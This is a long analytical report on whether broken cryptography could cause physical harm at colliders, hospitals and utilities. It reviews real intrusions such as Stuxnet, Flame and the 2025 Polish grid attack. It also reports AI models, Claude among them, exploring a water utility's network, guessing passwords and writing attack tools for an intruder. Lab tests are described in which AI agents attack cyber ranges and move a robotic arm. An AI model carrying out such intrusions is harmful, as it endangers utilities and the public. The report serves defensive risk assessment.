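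An attacker who could forge control messages might make the interlock dump the beam unnecessarily, and operators would then need hours to prepare another. Preventing a necessary dump would be much harder. The attacker would have to tamper with the detectors' alarm thresholds, which engineers load from software, or with the interlock's inputs. Operators can bypass some inputs for testing, but only while the beam is too weak to cause damage. Several systems detect the same kinds of failure, so changing one threshold would often not be enough. Comparing the loaded thresholds with an offline copy before each fill would reveal most tampering.

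Separate systems protect people at the LHC. CERN (2011) lists one that controls who enters and another that determines whether the machine is safe for beam or for access. In a common design, two relays in series must both close before the beam can run, and opening a door breaks the circuit. A forged badge might let an unauthorized person through a door, but it could not keep the beam on while the door was open.

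### The magnet failure of September 2008

The magnets store more energy than the beams, over 10 gigajoules at full design strength, or about 28 times as much as one beam. Some of that energy escaped on 19 September 2008, when a faulty connection between two magnets heated up as engineers were raising the current in one sector of the LHC, with no beam in the machine. CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009) attributes the fault to a small electrical resistance in the connection. An electric arc followed, and about 6 tons of helium escaped from the magnets' cooling system, according to *Upgrade on risk analysis following the 080919 incident in the LHC* by Chorowski, Fydrych and colleagues (2010).

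The gas pressure pushed magnets weighing many tonnes out of place. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) describes how engineers had to warm the sector to room temperature before they could open and inspect the connections. They eventually removed 53 magnets, and the LHC did not run again until November 2009. Escaping helium can suffocate people in a tunnel, but CERN reported that safety procedures were in force and nobody was at risk.

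The accident shows how much damage the stored energy can do. A bad joint caused it while the current was within its permitted range, so it isn't evidence that a forged command could release that energy. The accident also shows that protective systems can have blind spots, because the detectors were not sensitive enough to catch the fault in time. CERN has since added more sensitive detectors and extra valves to release the gas. To repeat the damage, an attacker would need to find another blind spot, which breaking cryptography would not reveal.

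Lost research time is a much more likely consequence. In 2023, ransomware caused a half-year shutdown of BESSY II, an electron accelerator in Berlin that produces X-rays for research, although CERN mentions no damage to the accelerator. CERN advises laboratories to keep back-ups that nobody can alter and to practise rebuilding everything from them. These measures would shorten recovery whether the intruder had stolen a password or forged a certificate.

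### Could a hijacked collider cause a wider catastrophe?

Before the LHC started, some people feared its collisions might create a black hole or other object that could destroy the Earth. CERN's safety assessment rejects this because cosmic rays, some with more energy than the LHC can produce, have been striking the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years. This argument doesn't depend on who controls the machine.

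When a proton of energy E strikes another at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about √(2 × E × 0.938), with everything in GeV (billion electronvolts). The most energetic cosmic rays reach about 10¹¹ GeV. If they are protons, this gives about 430 TeV, roughly 30 times the 14 TeV of an LHC proton collision at design energy.

An attacker could not close that gap by sending commands to the accelerator. A proton's energy in GeV is about 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the radius of its curve in metres. For the LHC that is 0.3 × 8.33 × 2,804, or about 7,000 GeV. Matching the collision energy of the strongest cosmic rays in the same tunnel would take magnets of about 250 tesla, and the existing magnets stop superconducting at far lower fields.

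One reasonable objection to the comparison with cosmic rays is that anything they create on Earth moves very fast and might pass straight through, whereas something created in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. CERN answers that electrically charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and that neutron stars and white dwarfs are dense enough to stop neutral ones. All these bodies still exist, so the realistic danger from a hijacked LHC is to its own equipment, and to staff if the access system also failed. The beam would stop in the magnets, shielding and surrounding rock, but the radioactivity it left there could delay repairs.

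### Medical and industrial accelerators

Hospitals use much smaller accelerators to treat cancer with X-rays or electrons, and even a delay in treatment can harm patients. *Cyberattacks on radiation oncology facilities*, from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), describes a ransomware attack on one supplier in April 2021 that affected more than 40 treatment centres in the United States. In 2020, an attack on a hospital network in Vermont delayed some patients' radiotherapy by up to 13 days, according to ASTRO's *Evolving threats in cybersecurity and radiation oncology*.

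A wrong dose would be worse. Between 1985 and 1987, a treatment accelerator called the Therac-25 accidentally gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its manufacturer had relied on faulty software for checks that hardware interlocks made in earlier models. This is the clearest evidence from any accelerator that bad commands can kill when no independent safeguard can block them.

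An outsider who could break cryptography might be able to send such commands. *The impact of cybersecurity in radiation oncology* describes how some manufacturers maintain treatment machines remotely. An attacker who could forge a maintenance technician's login might reach the machine or the computers that store treatment plans. A plan specifies the dose, the angles and the shape of the beam. Detectors in the beam's path can stop the beam when it has delivered the planned dose, but they would not detect a change to the plan itself. Staff would need to compare the plan with a copy that the doctor approved and the hospital kept off the network. Hospitals can also unplug the maintenance connection while treating patients.

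Industrial accelerators sterilise medical supplies, modify the silicon in computer chips and X-ray cargo. Shielding and door interlocks protect the workers, much as they do in a laboratory. A forged setting on a sterilising machine could harm people far away by leaving a batch of syringes contaminated. Manufacturers can detect an inadequate dose with small dosimeters that travel through the beam with the products and record the dose without a connection to the control system.

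## Case reports: how real attacks on infrastructure got in

Attackers have blacked out parts of Ukraine, destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, stopped a turbine in Poland and caused flooding at American water utilities. Investigators have not traced any of this damage to broken cryptography. Attackers broke a cryptographic method in only one case below, the spying program Flame, which did no known physical damage.

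The table covers 13 attacks or campaigns. Its third column describes the step that gave the attackers control of the equipment, or brought them closest to it. "Broken" means they defeated the mathematics behind the cryptography. "Stolen" means they used someone else's secret key. "Bypassed" means they got in with a password or through a flaw or wrong setting, so any cryptography would have accepted them as genuine. "Absent" means the equipment required no cryptographic proof.

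| Attack | Safeguard that failed | Cryptography | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | Isolation from outside networks; trust in signed software | Stolen | Destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges |
| Flame, Middle East, found in 2012 | Windows' check that updates come from Microsoft | Broken | None known |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Remote logins that needed only a password | Bypassed | Cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours |
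| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | Separation of the control network | Absent | Cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Separation of the safety controllers; their key switch | Absent | Made a petrochemical plant shut down safely |
| Viasat, Europe, February 2022 | A wrongly configured VPN device | Bypassed | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems |
| Ukraine's grid, October 2022 | Separation of the supervisory system | Bypassed | Cut power; the number of customers is not public |
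| Unitronics controllers, United States, from November 2023 | Default passwords on exposed controllers | Bypassed | Disrupted water utilities and other sites |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | Probably a weak password | Bypassed | Released water for four hours |
| Poland's energy sites, December 2025 | Remote logins that needed only a password; default passwords | Bypassed | Stopped a steam turbine and cut contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms |
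| Monterrey water utility, Mexico, January 2026 | Defences of the office network | Bypassed | None known |
| Rockwell controllers, United States, from March 2026 | Separation from the internet | Absent, or possibly an exposed key | Disrupted some sites |
| American water systems, July 2026 | Separation from the internet | Mostly absent | Caused flooding and loss of pressure |

Attackers bypassed cryptography in seven cases, encountered none in four, stole keys in one and broke the cryptography in one. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the proportions are rough. The table omits, for instance, an attack on a Danish waterworks. DNV's *Safeguarding society's digital backbone* describes how intruders changed the water pressure until pipes burst and hundreds of homes lost their supply.

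### Stolen keys, stolen passwords and a switch in the wrong position

Stuxnet probably entered Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz on memory sticks, since the control network had no internet connection. Its drivers, the software through which Windows operates hardware, had valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows treated them as genuine. The plant's controllers did not check signatures. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, according to *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026).

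After researchers found Stuxnet, the issuing authority revoked the two companies' certificates. Revocation works against a stolen key but not against a broken signature method.

In December 2015 attackers used infected email attachments to steal passwords from three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They logged in remotely and opened breakers at about 30 substations while the operators watched. They also replaced the firmware in devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Ukraine could do this quickly because its staff still knew how to run the grid manually.

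A year later, malware called Industroyer sent its own commands to a substation near Kyiv, using grid protocols that did not authenticate the sender. In October 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes, attackers cut power by sending commands through a substation's own supervisory software. The security company Mandiant investigated but could not determine how they had first entered the office network.

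Triton is the most worrying of these cases because it targeted safety controllers, which are meant to work independently of a plant's ordinary controls and shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. The attackers reached these controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. A physical key switch on the controllers should have blocked new programs, but someone had left it in the "Program" position. The attackers' code then failed one of the controllers' internal checks, and the plant shut down safely. Vakhnovskyi blames poor separation between the safety network and the others. A safety controller that shares a network with ordinary equipment is therefore weaker evidence that a plant is protected than a hardwired circuit is.

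The attack on Viasat began on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Viasat reported that intruders entered its management network through a misconfigured VPN device and sent ordinary management commands that erased part of the modems' memory. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring but kept generating electricity automatically. The satellite was undamaged, and the attackers did not need to break its radio link.

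### A dam in Norway

In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in western Norway. It released 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone stopped it, according to ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*. The total was about 7,200 cubic metres, or roughly three Olympic swimming pools. One fully open gate at the fictional Larkfield Dam would release as much in 36 seconds.

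Nobody was hurt. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the dam mainly serves a fish farm, and officials think the intruders exploited a weak password on its web control panel. A better password might have kept them out. The consequences were minor because the valve was small, and they would have been just as minor if the intruders had forged a login.

### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

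On 29 December 2025, one group attacked wind farms, solar farms and heating plants across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national incident-response team, describes at least 30 wind and solar farms whose VPN devices were exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Energy companies often reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of the farms.

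At most of the farms, the attackers used a default account to load corrupted firmware into the controllers that linked the site to the grid operator. The controllers ran four different firmware versions, and only the newest could check an update's signature. No owner had switched the check on, and a flaw in that version could have let the attackers bypass it anyway. The farms kept generating electricity, and analyses indicated that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the grid that day.

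A second report, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, concerns a heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attackers reached the plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. The network wrongly allowed any connected device to contact any other, and one controller at the plant still had its default password. The attackers stopped other controllers there and locked them with new passwords, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

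Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, so no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska recommends that plants treat private mobile networks as if they were the internet and block contact between devices on them. Blocking that contact would have closed this route even to someone with the right password.

### Flame: a certificate forged by breaking a hash function

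The Flame malware is the closest precedent for an attack by a computationally strong adversary. Researchers discovered it in May 2012. It recorded keystrokes, conversations and screens, mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Israel had developed it together. Flame spread between computers on a local network by posing as Microsoft's Windows Update service. Windows accepted the false update because it had a valid signature that led back to Microsoft.

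A signature covers only a file's hash, so if two files have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. Such a pair is called a collision. A good hash function makes collisions practically impossible to find, but they can be found for MD5, which dates from 1991. Flame's creators prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One looked harmless, and an automated Microsoft licensing service signed it. That signature was also valid on the other certificate, which let its holder sign software that every version of Windows would trust. The attackers did not have to factor anything or steal Microsoft's key, so a longer RSA key would not have stopped them.

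Cryptographers had long warned about MD5. *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (Fillinger and Stevens, 2015) traces weaknesses in MD5's central component to papers from 1993 and 1996, and the first full collisions to 2004. Those collisions seemed to pose little danger, because the two files could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data. In 2007 Stevens and two colleagues found a way to start with two very different files and add filler until their hashes matched. The following year a team that included Stevens used this method to forge the certificate of an authority that web browsers trusted. They used a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, according to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*.

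Microsoft then banned MD5 signatures by the certificate authorities in its programme from 15 January 2009, as Stevens told Communications of the ACM. But its own licensing service continued to use them. The forged certificate's validity begins on 19 February 2010, 13 months after the ban and five and a half years after the first collisions. Fillinger and Stevens write that Microsoft knew about MD5's weaknesses and had put great effort into replacing it, but overlooked this service. A utility could easily make the same mistake when it replaces RSA. It should check the certificates its equipment uses, because some equipment may still rely on an old method after a policy forbids it.

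Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) acknowledges that the licensing service had another fault. Attackers could have used its certificates to sign software for versions of Windows older than Vista without finding a collision. Vista and later versions rejected those certificates because of a field they did not recognise, and Flame's creators needed the collision only to remove that field.

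Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the attack from one surviving certificate. They estimate that each collision took about 2⁴⁹·³ MD5 calculations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core, which 560 cores could finish in three days. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, that would cost $2,000. But the attackers probably needed many attempts because they had to predict exactly what the licensing service would sign, including the certificate's serial number. A search that didn't exploit MD5's weaknesses would have taken about 48,000 times as much computation per collision.

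The creators needed real expertise, but Fillinger and Stevens found no sign that the techniques were ahead of published research. The creators' attack took about 27 times as much computation as the best public method. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, they used an unpublished variant. They may have developed it before Stevens released free software for such attacks in 2009.

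### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft issued an emergency update on 3 June 2012, about a week after researchers made Flame public. The update revoked all the licensing service's certificates, past and present, not only those found in Flame. The service's new certificates could not be used to sign software, and they came from a separate authority that Windows computers did not trust.

Microsoft also made Windows Update trust only files signed under a new certificate reserved for that purpose (Threatpost, *Microsoft details Flame hash collision attack*, 2012). Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft waited until this first update was widely installed before making further changes. This was sensible because Microsoft was using the update service to repair the service itself.

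The new licensing certificates used SHA-1, a hash function in which cryptographers had found weaknesses in 2005 and for which researchers published a collision in 2017. Restricting what the certificates could do was therefore the more lasting repair. Even an attacker who forged one could no longer use it to pass off software as Microsoft's. Controller manufacturers can apply the same rule by using one key for firmware and a different one for licences, logins and everything else.

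A power station would probably respond more slowly than Microsoft did, because many Windows computers install updates automatically, while some controllers have no way to cancel a trusted key.

### AI at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, to break into several Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the part of the campaign that involved a water and drainage utility in Monterrey.

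The attacker had already entered the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial systems and identified it as important, although it had not been told to look for control equipment. The server's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

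Claude also wrote most of the attacker's tools, including a 17,000-line program that it corrected as parts of it failed. Dragos stresses that the techniques were publicly known and that Claude's main contribution was speed. Claude found the route to the industrial systems within hours, even though the attacker showed little knowledge of them. Dragos advises utilities to monitor traffic inside their control networks as well as at the boundary, because they will have less time to react after an attacker breaks into the office network.

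A good password was enough in this case, but the models available in January 2026 had not produced the cryptographic results that came later that year. If guessing the password failed, an attacker with a newer model might look for a software flaw or a weak key.

### Exposed controllers in the United States

The joint warning *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF, 2026) describes attacks since March on controllers that their owners had connected directly to the internet. The attackers changed what operators saw on their screens, and some victims suffered disruption and financial loss. In a similar campaign that began in 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 controllers made by Unitronics.

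The 2026 attackers connected to the controllers using the kind of programming software that the manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, supplies to its customers. Many Rockwell controllers use a secret key to check that such software is genuine. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) acknowledges that someone could extract this key from the software and then change a controller's program with another tool. Researchers had reported the problem in 2019, and CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in March 2026, SecurityWeek reports.

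The agencies' warning refers owners to Rockwell's advice about the key but does not say that these attackers used the key. They may not have needed it, since the genuine software already passes the check. If they did use it, the count of stolen keys rises to two, but either way nobody had to compute the key.

Rockwell says it cannot fix the flaw with a software patch. It recommends turning the controller's key switch to "Run". Where that isn't practical, owners can use the security extension for the EtherNet/IP protocol. The extension works with either certificates or preinstalled keys, and the preinstalled keys are the better choice against an adversary who can break public-key cryptography.

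In July 2026 attackers reached more than 100 American water systems, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. They locked operators out by changing passwords and disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water and some ran equipment by hand for long periods. The attacks also caused flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

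One utility discovered changes to its control programs only after noticing discrepancies at several sites. Offline copies of the programs would make such changes easier to find. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* notes that nobody has confirmed whether attackers used Rockwell's exposed key in Minnesota, where they disrupted more than 30 communities.

### Is cryptography rarely the weak point?

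These cases suggest that cryptography is rarely the weak point, and the best reason to think so is cost. A default password is free, whereas factoring even an obsolete 1,024-bit RSA key would cost around $30 million. Sophisticated attackers also have reason to save their best methods. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, told Axios' *The Big One* that using up the strongest tools on everything at once would make no sense. In the same article, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argues that AI is enlarging existing weaknesses rather than creating entirely new risks.

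The cases are weaker evidence about undiscovered attacks. A successful forgery produces a normal-looking log entry, because the signature verifies. When researchers found Flame, it had been active since at least 2010 and perhaps since 2007. In Poland the attackers erased the VPN devices, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them. It also could not determine how the attackers learned the new password of the mobile router they used to get out of the wind farm's network. Reused passwords and known software flaws explain the Polish attacks well, and nothing points to a cryptographic break. But when so little evidence survives, investigators could mistake a broken key for a stolen password.

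Investigators also see a biased selection of attacks, because destruction attracts attention and an intruder who only listens may go unnoticed. Even a destructive attack can look like an accident. The Polish plant first blamed its stopped turbine on maintenance contractors, and CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks that day. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports that the attackers who struck American water systems in July had also hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

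Bias in which attacks get explained could change the count considerably. Suppose investigators correctly explain 80 percent of ordinary attacks but only 20 percent of those that break cryptography. The 12 ordinary cases in the table would then represent 15 real ones, and Flame would represent five, so the share of attacks that broke cryptography would be 25 percent instead of 8 percent. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The sample is also small for the most specialised attacks. WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Threat Awareness* (2023) counted only eight known families of malware built for industrial systems.

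The most serious objection is that attackers can change their methods, as Flame's creators did. They could sign software for older versions of Windows without breaking any cryptography, but newer versions blocked that method, so they turned to cryptanalysis. An AI that made forgery easy would give other attackers the same option, including groups that could never have assembled a team of cryptographers.

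Defenders are closing the easier routes. In Poland, operators' computers that did not use the default password survived because the attackers could not guess the right one. The American agencies tell owners to take controllers off the internet and put them behind a secure gateway. This would have prevented many of the attacks in 2026, but it makes the gateway's cryptography more important. The agencies also recommend leaving the key switch on "Run", which would still protect the controller's program if that cryptography failed.

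## Laboratory tests: broken device cryptography, physical damage and AI agents

The people who run a laboratory test know exactly what the attacker did, which investigators of real attacks often don't. Researchers have broken the cryptography in radios and controllers that utilities use, and engineers have destroyed a generator using only commands. More recently, AI agents have attacked simulated networks and real control equipment. None of these tests broke a device's cryptography and then used that break to damage a machine, so each is evidence about only part of an attack.

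### A radio cipher with a short key

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a European standard for two-way radios, best known for its use by police and ambulance services. Utilities also use it for remote control, because it can carry a command to a substation or pumping station that has no cable. From the 1990s, the European standards body ETSI let outsiders see TETRA's ciphers only under a confidentiality agreement.

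Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and published their findings in *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023). TEA1, the cipher for commercial users such as utilities, takes an 80-bit key but shrinks it to 32 bits before using it. A computer that tries ten million keys a second would need almost four billion years to try every 80-bit key, but about seven minutes to try every 32-bit key. Anyone within radio range, even the fast adversary, could therefore recover the key and read the messages.

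ETSI denied that the short key was a backdoor and said export rules had determined the cipher's strength. The researchers alerted the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited until July 2023 to publish, which gave manufacturers and owners about 19 months to prepare. ETSI issued revised standards with new ciphers in October 2022. Manufacturers could correct some other flaws with new firmware, but they could not fix TEA1, so owners had to switch to a different cipher or add a second layer of encryption.

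In August 2025 the same researchers reported that one such second layer was also weak. A radio made by Sepura offered AES encryption with a 128-bit key, but one version reduced the key to 56 bits. They also found that if a network keeps TEA1 for its older radios and uses the same network key with a stronger cipher, breaking TEA1 helps an attacker decrypt traffic protected by the stronger cipher. A utility that replaces any cryptography gradually should give the new method its own keys.

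The most important finding for remote control in 2025 was that TETRA does not authenticate individual messages, so an attacker may be able to insert false data even if the cipher is sound. The researchers recommended protecting control traffic with TLS or a VPN on top of the radio link. That is good advice, but it usually makes public-key cryptography the main barrier, so utilities should also use a preinstalled key where their equipment allows.

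The researchers worked on radio equipment in a laboratory and did not attack a working utility. Whether a false message would open or close a particular breaker depends on the control protocol inside the radio message and on the receiving equipment.

### One key for a whole family of controllers

In October 2022 the security company Claroty reported that it had recovered a secret key from Siemens's S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers. Siemens had introduced the key in 2013 and built the same one into every controller of a product line because, it said, there was no practical way at the time to distribute and manage separate keys in industrial plants. Claroty used an earlier software flaw to run its own code on a controller and read the key from memory. Someone who had the key and could reach another controller of that line could recover its passwords and take control of it.

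Claroty relied on a software flaw and did not break the underlying mathematics. An adversary who could solve discrete logarithms would not have needed the flaw. Siemens used an elliptic-curve method and included the matching public keys in its engineering software, so such an adversary could have calculated the private key without access to a controller. Eli Biham, Sara Bitan and colleagues had already warned in *Rogue7* (2019) that controllers of the same model shared a key pair.

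Siemens had a replacement on sale in 2021, more than a year before Claroty published. New firmware and a new version of the engineering software protect connections with TLS and let each controller have its own key. The better method took about eight years to reach customers, who then had to update both the controllers and the software. The changeover is probably still incomplete, because owners update control equipment slowly. An adversary who can break public-key methods could still defeat TLS, but with separate keys, computing one key is no longer enough to take over a whole product line.

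### A generator destroyed by its own breaker

In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory tested whether commands alone could wreck a 27-ton, 2.25 MW diesel generator. A generator on a grid has to turn in step with all the others. If a breaker disconnects it and then reconnects it out of step, the grid abruptly forces its shaft back into step. The engineers altered the instructions in a digital relay meant to protect the generator, so that the relay repeatedly disconnected it and reconnected it out of step.

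Pieces of the coupling flew off, smoke poured out, and the generator failed within about three minutes, as Andy Greenberg describes in *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator* (2020). The engineers paused between blows to take measurements, so a real attack might have been quicker.

The test, known as Aurora, is strong evidence that digital access can cause permanent damage. It provides little evidence of how an attacker would get that access, because the engineers started with full control of the relay and complete knowledge of the site. Results from one diesel generator also apply imperfectly to a large steam turbine, although the same kind of force acts on both. The breaker may be in a substation owned by another company, so a plant can't rule out the danger by securing only its own network.

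NERC warned utilities about the danger in 2007 and issued a more detailed recommendation in 2010. Owners can fit a relay that compares the generator's rotation with the grid's and disconnects the generator, or keeps it from reconnecting, when the two differ. The control-systems engineer Joe Weiss has complained for years that few utilities installed these relays. Mark Zeller, of the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, explained in *Myth or Reality* how ordinary relays can also reduce the risk with the right settings.

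Either kind of relay provides independent protection only if an attacker can't reprogram it along with the first relay. Owners can keep it off the network and require technicians to change its settings at the panel.

### AI agents on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets AI agents attack them. The range closest to a power station is Cooling Tower, where the agent tries to disrupt a plant's control software, according to Slashdot. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. Zero Energy, which has no industrial equipment, imitates a better-protected company that does sensitive research.

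| Range | Model | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Not solved |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | Not solved |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones (office) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
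| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (protected office) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not solved |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run |

The two models that failed Cooling Tower got stuck in the office part of the network. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 failed there rather than on the control system, which comes later in the seven-step attack. For the same reason, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions against concluding that the first version of Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Crossing from the office to the plant was the harder part, which supports the usual advice to segment networks.

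The newer version soon overcame that obstacle. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded three times, the first successes by any model on this range. AISI tested both versions in spring 2026, and the models that solved Zero Energy later that year would probably do better.

Zero Energy is a harder test of whether agents can get through an office network. Its builders did not deliberately include a route to success, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its protections included a separate workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The agents had to recover the stored hash of an administrator's password. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography, network protocols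 and operating systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Factoring one 1,024-bit RSA key would cost $30 million, enough to pay for almost 180,000 runs at the lower price. An attacker who can choose between factoring a key and running an agent would usually try the agent first.

A misconfigured router gave the agents an unintended advantage by letting them pose as machines inside the network without first breaking into the outer ones. Real companies make such mistakes too, but the result is weaker evidence about networks with correctly configured routers.

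### AI agents on real control equipment

The consulting company Booz Allen gave AI models a more realistic industrial target, an isolated test site in Virginia that represented a factory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes hundreds of devices at the site, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models only where the parts of the network began and ended. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last one they took control of the arm and moved it. The models needed a person's approval before any physical action.

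In one run, an AI model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so being able to break cryptography would have helped them little. They saved time on work that had previously taken several specialists days to do.

One model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Anyone who controlled that gateway could command all fourteen without forging a signature. A plant can reduce this risk by closing unused connections and blocking commands the gateway never needs to send.

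Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. A controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. But the models often found another method, so owners should check that nobody can change such a setting over the network.

The security company Frenos tested how well AI models plan attacks separately from how well they execute them. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the results of 2,520 attempts by ten unnamed models to construct a complete attack plan from information about a target. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but three others that Frenos also considered advanced succeeded only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded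 in 36.2 percent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 percent.

These percentages are not the chances of a successful attack, because a plan can fail at the first device that behaves unexpectedly. Frenos used a simple setup, and co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools might have raised the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports another test, in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities use.

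### How a live plant differs

AISI started its agents with access to the network, which an attacker on the internet would first have to break into. AISI says its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on its computers, but still had no security staff watching and responding. AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. It also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

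Staff at a live plant might notice a 15-hour intrusion but could easily miss a 16-minute one. They would need an automatic way to disconnect the control network from the office network, and controllers that can run safely on their own afterwards. Without such controllers, disconnecting might itself cause an outage.

In other respects a live plant may be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old equipment found in most organisations, whereas many plants have default passwords, forgotten modems and controllers that accept commands without checking them. Many controllers in CERN's tests crashed when they received malformed traffic, so an agent could do accidental damage while exploring a live system it doesn't understand. Utilities that want to test their defences with AI should use a copy or spare equipment, and keep Booz Allen's rule that a person must approve physical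 actions.

### What has to come together for physical harm

To damage equipment or injure people deliberately, an attacker generally needs access, a command that the equipment accepts, knowledge of the physical process, and a failure of independent protection. The Idaho engineers had all four at the start. Breaking cryptography can provide the access, the accepted command, and part of the knowledge.

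| Condition | What breaking cryptography adds | What an AI agent adds without breaking it | Safeguard that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Forged logins and VPN connections | Guessed passwords and overlooked routes | Data diode; a remote line left unplugged |
| An accepted command | Forged commands or updates, where the equipment checks them | Use of the equipment's own protocols | Switch that disables remote control; key switch on "Run" |
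| Knowledge of the process | Decrypted drawings and readings | Fast reading of manuals and mapping of the network | Very little, so designers should assume the attacker knows the plant |
| Failure of independent protection | Nothing, if the protection checks no keys and accepts no remote changes | The same, although an agent may find protection that is less independent than its owner thinks | Hardwired limits that staff test regularly |

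Secrecy about the process is a poor safeguard even where encryption holds. In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released about 840 pages on the Aurora test in reply to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name. An AI agent can also work out a good deal about the process from the labels on operators' screens.

Some kinds of harm require fewer conditions. An intruder who doesn't understand the pumps can still interrupt the water supply by erasing controllers. A protective shutdown prevents damage but still cuts off electricity. An unstaffed site might also have no independent protection to defeat.

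Suppose a plant uses plain Modbus behind a VPN. An attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting through the VPN, after which the controllers accept any command. The attacker then has a 50 percent chance of understanding the process well enough to cause damage, and the independent protection has a 2 percent chance of failing. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 2,000 chance of damage. If a cryptographic break raises the chance of access to 90 percent, the chance of damage rises to about 1 in 110. If an AI also raises the chance of understanding the process to 90 percent, it rises to about 1 in 60.

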